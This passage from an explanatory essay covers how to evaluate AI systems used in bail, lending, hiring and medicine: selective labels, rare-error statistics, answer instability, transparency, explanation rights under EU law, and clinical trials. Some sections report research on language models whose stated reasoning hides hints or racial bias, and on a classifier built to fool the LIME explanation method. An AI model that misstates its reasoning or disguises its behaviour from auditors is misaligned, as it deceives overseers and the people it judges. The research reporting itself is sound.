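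One partial remedy uses differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier bail research that relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to more and less lenient judges. If a lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 similar defendants and police arrested 100 of them, the possible arrest rate had all 1,000 been released would narrow to between 10% and 20%, depending on how many of the 100 she detained would have been arrested.

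Another remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with experts' verdicts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes this for cases that experts decide consistently. This is reasonable if the experts are right in those cases, but it cannot show whether a machine would do better than they do. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify. The most direct solution is to give some people the opposite decision and see what happens. An employer could hire a few applicants whom its software had rejected, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing people it considered dangerous, or detaining people it considered safe, for the sake of better data.

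Even when an outcome can be observed, it is often a proxy for the one that matters. Rearrest is a poor measure of crime, since police never learn of many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people. Evaluations can rely on poor proxies just as predictions can. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah system, claims that its AI matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to Becker's Hospital Review, this figure comes from 500 urgent-care cases that the company reviewed. It measures agreement with doctors' treatment plans, not what happened to the patients, and the cases were not prescription renewals.

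Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* has since reported that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it covered only cases the first doctor had not approved. The disagreements between doctors also suggest that 100% agreement would be an odd target. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, and the state has begun an independent review.

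Every estimate of reliability eventually goes out of date, as patients change and suppliers update their software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating tests over time, because a system can get worse without anyone noticing.

A tool can also do well on average but badly for one group. If a test detects 95% of cases in a group that makes up 80% of patients with the disease, and 70% of cases in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is 90%. Counting errors separately for each group can show the difference, although small groups may have too few cases for a reliable estimate. When base rates differ between groups, a tool usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Uneven errors do more damage when many employers use the same tool to screen job applicants.

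### Rare and grave errors

Some errors are so harmful that they must be extremely rare, which is hard to confirm by testing. After *n* independent cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It follows from the fact that a system with a true error rate *q* has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of making no errors in *n* cases. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n* when *q* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

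Once doctors in Utah have reviewed the first 250 AI-driven prescription renewals in a drug class, reviewers check a random 10% of later ones, according to Fortune (2026). (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the figure as 250 patients and doesn't mention drug classes.) Even if those 250 renewals contained no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. That may be acceptable if the error is a needless delay, but few people would accept it for a fatal drug interaction. To show that such an error happens less than once in 10,000 renewals, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 renewals without finding one. If they checked one renewal in ten, the system would have to issue about 300,000 first.

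The rule also holds only if someone would have noticed any error. When a study claims that no harms occurred, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. The Utah Office of AI Policy said in its update that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. This is reassuring, but a patient who feels dizzy for a month may never connect the dizziness to a prescription renewal and report it.

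Safety engineers face the same problem with much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that from experience alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Engineers therefore also analyze how a system could fail. This analysis is much harder for a language model, because nobody can yet list its parts and work out how each might fail.

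No doctor's record could rule out a one-in-10,000 error either. Three thousand renewals without a serious mistake show only that a doctor's rate of such mistakes is probably below 0.1%. But different doctors tend to make different mistakes, while a flaw in one program can affect every patient with the same combination of drugs. Cases without a mistake provide very little evidence about that flaw if none of them included the combination. A major software update also weakens the evidence from earlier cases, because a different program will decide the later ones.

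### Different answers to the same case

A conventional scoring tool gives the same score whenever it receives the same facts, but a language model may not. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, which the user can often reduce by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Even then the answers can vary, possibly because different servers round numbers or order calculations slightly differently.

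Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They used 500 questions based on US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. Each question gave the facts and the best arguments for both sides, and asked who should win. They asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

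A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently in different runs. The cases had divided real judges too, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models' inconsistency to the conduct of James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from office. The parties to a close case are entitled to a decision based on reasons, even when both sides have good ones.

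These models date from 2024, but later ones still have the problem. In a test described in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, again at zero temperature. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts, and two runs disagreed on an average of 6.4% of them. The same chatbot won overall in every run. That is enough for ranking chatbots, but a decision about a defendant or a patient would rest on a single answer, which might differ on another run.

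Some newer systems, called "decision models", are much more consistent. They return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave five of them the same 50 comparisons twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model repeated all its verdicts exactly, while language models repeated between 86.2% and 92.6% of theirs. The decision model still made confident errors, many of which the language models shared.

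Two patients with the same illness rarely describe it in the same words, so variation in a system's answers when the wording changes probably matters more in practice than variation between identical runs. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. Some answers became wrong while others became right, so comparing average scores would have missed the problem.

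Leading questions also affect models' answers. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, one phrased positively and the other negatively, with the same documents for both. The phrasing alone affected the models' conclusions, and the inconsistency grew when a simulated patient kept pressing a point over a long conversation. A patient who badly wants a treatment to work may therefore get a different account of the evidence from one who doubts it.

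Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote their cases to change the patient's gender or tone. When the patient used more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, far more than the doctors' did. Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. The doctors' stability in this second analysis means little, because the cases were selected for it. Averaged across all the kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, and two other models lost 13 or more. MedGemma lost only 1.3, though it was among the least accurate to begin with. All five models tested are now fairly old.

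Rabanser and colleagues provide more recent evidence, though from outside medicine and law. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general research tasks, running each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. The newest models generally handled rewording somewhat better, and their stated confidence was noticeably better calibrated.

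Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. An institution can reduce the risk of unpredictable failures by running each case several times, in different wordings, and sending any case with mixed answers to a person. That would catch many borderline cases, but not errors that the model makes every time.

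## Transparency and what it is for

Transparency is access to information about a system or a decision. For example, patients and regulators will not know what a hospital learns from repeatedly testing its system unless the hospital tells them. There are four kinds of transparency: disclosure that AI is used, evidence of how the system was built and tested, a model that someone can inspect, and reasons for the individual decision. An institution can provide any one of these and withhold the rest.

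### Who needs which kind

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a bank whose software automatically rejects a customer's loan application on its website. She cannot see why, or whether the software rejects a disproportionate share of women.

If the bank disclosed that software made the decision, she could find out what rights she has and perhaps ask for an employee to look at her case, but she still couldn't judge whether the refusal was right. EU law has required more disclosure since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act became generally applicable. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the article covers products that talk to users, generate images, audio, video or text, or score people's emotions or biometrics, even if they are not classified as high-risk.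 Software that scores loan applications in the background does none of these things, but data protection law already requires the bank to reveal fully automated decisions.

Evidence of testing includes error rates, results for separate groups and a description of the people in the test. The bank needs this evidence before it buys the software, and a regulator can use it to stop a bad system. An auditor who counted refusals by sex could find discrimination that no single customer could detect. Bias audits of hiring tools are based on the same idea. The customer learns little from an error rate, since software that is right about 95% of applicants may be wrong about her.

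Inspecting a model means tracing how it turns facts into an output. Developers, auditors and court-appointed experts can do this to find a faulty rule that nobody thought to test for, but most customers could not make use of the code.

The customer most needs the reasons for her own refusal. If she learns that the bank counted a payment as missed when she had made it, she can have the record corrected and apply again. A bank employee reviewing the refusal needs the same reasons, as does a judge deciding whether they were lawful. They are less useful to an auditor, because each of 10,000 refusals can have a respectable reason while the overall pattern is discriminatory.

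Zuiderveen Borgesius gives several reasons why AI systems are opaque. Most people lack the expertise to understand them, and even the experts who built one may not know how it will behave on certain data. Secrecy by companies and states is another cause, and the only one that publishing a model would remove.

### Interpretable models and validated black boxes

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a "black box" as a predictive model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand. An interpretable model provides the reasoning behind each prediction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, is the best-known critic of black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain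 black boxes afterwards.

Rudin argues that a complicated model need not be more accurate than a simple one when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record. People often accept black boxes because they assume otherwise. One of her example models uses only three rules to predict whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Anyone can see that the first rule uses the defendant's sex, and can object to it.

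Rudin also argues that black boxes hide mistakes. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, which rated the air as good in places where it was dangerous. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. That doubt is reasonable for a table of facts about a defendant but less convincing for long case files, since nobody has yet built an interpretable model that reads them as well as a language model does.

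The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long relied on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He holds that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works. Durán and Jongsma take a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Under their account, called computational reliabilism, someone is justified in believing a system's output if the process that produces it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, tests of robustness, expert knowledge and the record of earlier systems. They add that a justified belief does not by itself settle what a doctor should do, because the patient's values also count.

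The analogy with drugs supports London up to a point. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although its mechanism is still uncertain. A convincing mechanism can also mislead doctors when no trial has tested the treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death. A trial published in 1991 found that 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

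But a drug is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on the people whose data trained it. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe models built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals gave them intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, and acting on it could have killed people. The researchers noticed the problem because that model consisted of readable rules. They rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same thing without anyone being able to tell.

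A trial in which some hospitals used the model to decide whom to send home could also have revealed the error, though only after harming patients. Validation can therefore justify relying on a black box if it tests the decision the system will affect. Inspection still takes little effort and can catch some errors earlier.

A prison sentence without reasons is harder to defend. Suppose a judge sends a man to prison for four years and says nothing else. No later outcome can show whether the sentence was right, so a record of accuracy cannot replace the missing reasons. Even if appeal courts had upheld 98% of the judge's earlier sentences, the man would not know whether she had counted someone else's conviction against him. The judge is also blaming him for something, and he cannot respond to that blame without knowing her reasons.

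An interpretable model would only partly solve this problem. The three-rule model could tell the man that it predicted an arrest because he had more than three prior offences. He would know exactly what caused the prediction, but he would still not know why a predicted arrest should add two years to his sentence. (In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores despite the secret formula.)

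### Explanations added afterwards

Many institutions already own black-box AI systems and would like to keep them while adding explanations. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe a common method, in which a developer trains a second, simpler model to imitate the black box's outputs and then presents the simpler model's reasoning as the explanation. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because the simpler model did not make the decision.

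Suppose a bank explains its black-box model's loan decisions using a second model that imitates it, and the two agree on 95% of 10,000 applicants. The other 500 receive an explanation that implies the opposite of what the bank decided. The explanation may also be wrong for many of the 9,500. If the black box relies on postcode and the imitation relies on income, they will often agree, since richer people tend to live in certain places. The bank would then tell an applicant that her income was too low when it had rejected her because of her postcode.

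Someone can also exploit this gap on purpose. LIME, a popular explanation method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the black box's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that judged real people by race alone. But it could recognise LIME's artificial copies and used an irrelevant feature to judge those, so the explanations pointed to that feature.

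For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that highlights the parts that most affected the output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Health Care*, point out that a map of a chest X-ray shows where the important area was but not what made it important. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung will probably assume that the software found what she would have looked for there. Some maps also depend little on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised the trained values inside image models and found that certain methods still produced very similar maps.

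Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers find faults and audit a system as a whole. For a decision about one patient, they recommend relying on thorough validation instead. Their position is close to London's, although he defends black boxes and they mainly criticize the explanations.

### The reasons a language model states

A language model can give reasons for its answers without a second model to explain it. Many recent models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and they can test this by changing something in the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

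In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. On average, explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

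Karvonen and Marks (2025) found something similar when they asked language models to screen job applicants, a task closer to a sensitive decision. When the prompts included realistic details about the company and the position, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates, but the written reasoning showed no sign of this. An applicant given that reasoning as an explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race had played a part.

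*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

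These models are now old, and asking a model directly whether it used a hint does not seem to solve the problem. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) found that models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use the hints.

Other results are more encouraging. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictory answers to ordinary questions, without planting hints, and found rates of unfaithful reasoning that ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. This finding is reassuring for a complicated calculation, but less so for a decision to reject an applicant, which a model can easily reach without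 writing anything down.

An institution should treat a language model's stated reason as a claim to test. If the stated reason for a rejection is a gap in employment, the employer can remove the gap and run the application again, several times and in different wordings. If the model still rejects the application, the gap was not decisive.

### The double-standard objection

People are not very good at explaining their decisions either. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), participants saw pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed a swap justified their choice by citing details that only the rejected face had.

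Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. A judge gives reasons in terms of facts, beliefs and aims, and nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. The law accepts her reasons even though she may not know what really moved her. They think we should generally accept the same kind of reasons from a machine. Demanding access to its inner workings would mean rejecting useful systems for a fault that every human decision-maker shares.

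One reply is that a judge's reasons matter even when they don't accurately describe how she reached her decision. If she writes that she reduced a sentence because the offender was young, the next young offender can ask for the same treatment, and an appeal court can ask why he did not get it. The published reason therefore constrains later decisions. An explanation written by a language model has this effect only if the institution adopts it as its own and applies it to other people.

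There are also grounds for demanding more from machines than from people. One program may decide thousands of cases, so a hidden flaw in it does more damage than one recruiter's prejudice. A program is also easier to examine. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) notes that an investigator can rerun an algorithm with a single fact changed, which is impossible with a recruiter's past decision. It seems reasonable to ask for information that a machine can easily provide, even if a person could not.

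Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them. Before a decision, an applicant needs to know the rules so that she can plan. Afterwards, she needs to know how the institution applied them to her so that she can point out a mistake or an unfair rule. Institutions such as banks and employers owe her this information because they have power over her that she cannot easily escape.

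If Vredenburgh is right, a bank can't excuse an opaque model by pointing out that its employees don't explain their decisions either, because refusing loans that way violates the same right. Under her argument, applicants need to know the rules and how the bank applied them to their case, which might not require access to the model. But the explanation must be true, so one drawn from an imitation of the black box would not satisfy the right if it gave the wrong reason.

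The right has drawbacks, which Zerilli and colleagues would presumably stress. If only a less accurate system could give reasons for a medical diagnosis, most patients would probably choose the more accurate system that gave none. Self-advocacy matters more when people can dispute the facts or the rule, as they usually can with a loan decision or a criminal sentence.

### One counterfactual explanation

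In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by telling a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. This needs no access to the model's workings. For a refused loan, if *x* is the set of facts about the applicant and *f* is the model, the explanation is the set of facts *x′* closest to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is "grant the loan".

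A hypothetical lender grants a loan to anyone who scores at least 29 points. An applicant earns €34,000 a year and has held her job for three years. She owes €5,000, has one missed payment on file, and lives in a district where many borrowers have defaulted.

| Fact | Rule | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €34,000 | +1 per €1,000 | +34 |
| Three years in her job | +2 per year | +6 |
| Debt of €5,000 | −1 per €1,000 | −5 |
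| One missed payment | −6 each | −6 |
| District with many defaults | −6 | −6 |
| Total | 29 needed | 23 |

She is six points short, so the lender writes, "With an income of €40,000, the loan would have been granted." This explanation is true, brief and easy to understand, and it gives her an income to aim for.

However, the lender would also have granted the loan if her record had shown no missed payment, if she had been in her job three years longer, or if she had lived in another district. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she could correct it this week, but the letter gives her no reason to look for it. She also doesn't learn that her district counted against her, which might be the best ground for a legal complaint. Which change is "closest" depends on how the lender compares €6,000 of income with three years of work or a different address, so a lender that wants to avoid complaints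 can choose the comparison that suits it.

The sentence is also true only if nothing else changes. Suppose she finds a new job that pays €40,000. She gains six points for income and loses six because she has just started the job, so she still has 23 points and the lender refuses her again.

Even a complete list of such changes would not show that the rules are justified. She could not tell from it whether people in her district really repay less often than people elsewhere with the same incomes and debts, or whether the lender refuses more women than men. For that, she would need evidence of testing, or an auditor who has it.

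### Legal rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision. An introductory recital mentions such an explanation, but Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, does not list it among the safeguards.

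The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked how it worked, the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK a score indicating very good credit, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to make the monthly payments.

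That court's expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula and the value the company had given her for each factor. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, but that a complex formula would not satisfy this right, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. However complex its system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used.

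The Court added that the Vienna judges could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That resembles a counterfactual explanation. But the invented lender's sentence about income would probably not be enough on its own, because the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had also used her address and payment record.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that the details were a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. CK therefore has a right to an account she can understand, and a judge or regulator can look at the protected details behind it.

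Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. The consolidated text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes tools for recruitment, credit scoring and the courts. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help. Diagnostic software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device comes under Annex I instead, so a patient usually cannot use Article 86 to ask about it.

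The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) notes that the right to explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request. It also wants official guidelines that tie explanations to the right to complain, and argues that without guidelines the right to explanation could become a formality.

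It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amending text on EUR-Lex also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

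The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs a screening tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86. Applicants whom the tool rejected without human involvement could still ask for one under the GDPR.

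## Medicine

A patient who cannot use Article 86 of the EU AI Act to ask how diagnostic software works may have little need for that explanation if someone has measured how often the software is right. Doctors already prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective.

### Why performance comes first

Medicine can put an AI's performance first because doctors, unlike judges, often find out later whether they were right. Drug regulators have also demanded trials for decades, so hospitals already have the ethics committees, statisticians and disease registries that a company needs to test its software. Most employers and courts would first have to build the equivalent.

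Patients and doctors also mostly want the same thing, the patient's recovery, whereas a loan applicant and a lender have different interests. A patient therefore has less need than a loan applicant to look for a conflict of interest in the reasons for a decision. That changes when somebody else's money is involved, for example when an insurer uses software to decide which treatments to pay for.

Performance is also a poor guide when the best treatment depends on what the patient values. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy et al., 2023) followed 1,643 men whose cancer had not spread when they were diagnosed. About 3% died of it within 15 years, with little difference between the three options. The cancer spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery, but surgery left more men with incontinence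 and sexual problems. Even perfect predictions of these risks for one man would not show how much risk of those side effects he would accept to halve his risk of spread. A doctor or a language model can ask him, but no accuracy figure can show that either recommended the right treatment.

Most of the evidence on medical AI therefore concerns narrower questions with an agreed answer, such as whether disease is present.

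### Autonomous eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment prevents much of this, but many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a system that screens for the damage without an eye doctor. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another screening in a year.

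The FDA's decision relied on a study by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and set advance targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. An independent centre used more detailed images to judge who had diabetic retinopathy. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, although the margin of error for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, below the target. It gave a result for 96% of the patients it should have been able to assess.

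Setting the targets in advance matters because a company that has seen its results can choose a standard they meet. The trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight, but earlier trials had established that treating this disease protects vision, so reliable detection is good evidence that patients benefit.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) report a later trial that tested whether patients get screened at all. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either AI screening during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group, so most of these patients would probably not have been examined without the software.

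The FDA has since authorized competing systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS, and payment now matters as much as accuracy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a July 2026 Medicare proposal to move 21 software services, including AI for diabetic eye disease, onto a new payment track in 2027. The law firm warns that paying for each use could encourage overuse, because each extra run of the software costs almost nothing.

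### Mammograms and chest X-rays

In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, AI had much less autonomy. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

In the trial's earlier results, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers in the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, including tumours that screening missed.

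Among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the interval's upper limit was below 1.20, and it was. Because the interval also includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

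The trial provides unusually strong evidence for letting software take over one of two readings, but little evidence about letting it take over both, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also took place in one part of Sweden with one AI system, and was not designed to measure the effect on deaths.

Chest X-rays come closer to full automation. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on existing X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. The tool flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%). Missing so few required a strict standard for calling an X-ray normal, so the tool cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. A hospital using it could therefore have automated about 8% of its chest X-ray reports.

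In the hospitals' own reports, radiologists had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, perhaps partly because they leave out findings they consider trivial. In a 2024 study of another commercial tool, Plesner's group found that the AI's mistakes were on average clinically more serious than the radiologists', a difference that a hospital would not notice if it counted only the number of misses.

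### Language models and doctors

Language models have produced the most striking results, mostly on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a short description, and the model or doctor then had to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft's best system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were not allowed to use search engines, consult colleagues or use AI, though they could do all three at work. The journal had also selected the cases as instructive, and none of the patients was healthy, so a system that always favoured rare diagnoses would do better on them than in a clinic.

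*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first released in 2024 and later expanded, used more ordinary material. Brodeur and colleagues gave a model and two senior doctors the records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using what was known when each patient arrived, the model found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, and the doctors did so in roughly half. The patients were real, but the model read notes that nurses and doctors had written after seeing them. It did not have to decide what to ask a patient, and nobody acted on its answers.

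A model that does well on written cases can lose most of its advantage when members of the public use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers entered the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group using whatever methods they normally would. Users left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the model's.

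Studies in working clinics are fewer, and their results are more modest. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which collaborated with OpenAI on the study. A language model checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of patients who later reported not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

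*A Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study of a Conversational Diagnostic AI in an Ambulatory Primary Care Clinic* (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients, whom it interviewed by text before their appointments. A doctor watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers rated its lists about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. A study of 100 patients would probably miss a dangerous error that occurs once in a thousand interviews.

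Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and would probably do better on the written cases. But the studies support a model that advises a clinician much more strongly than a model that treats patients without one.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has nevertheless begun to test the second arrangement. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules for a company while the company tries out a product. The office's contract with Doctronic is final, although the office published it under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

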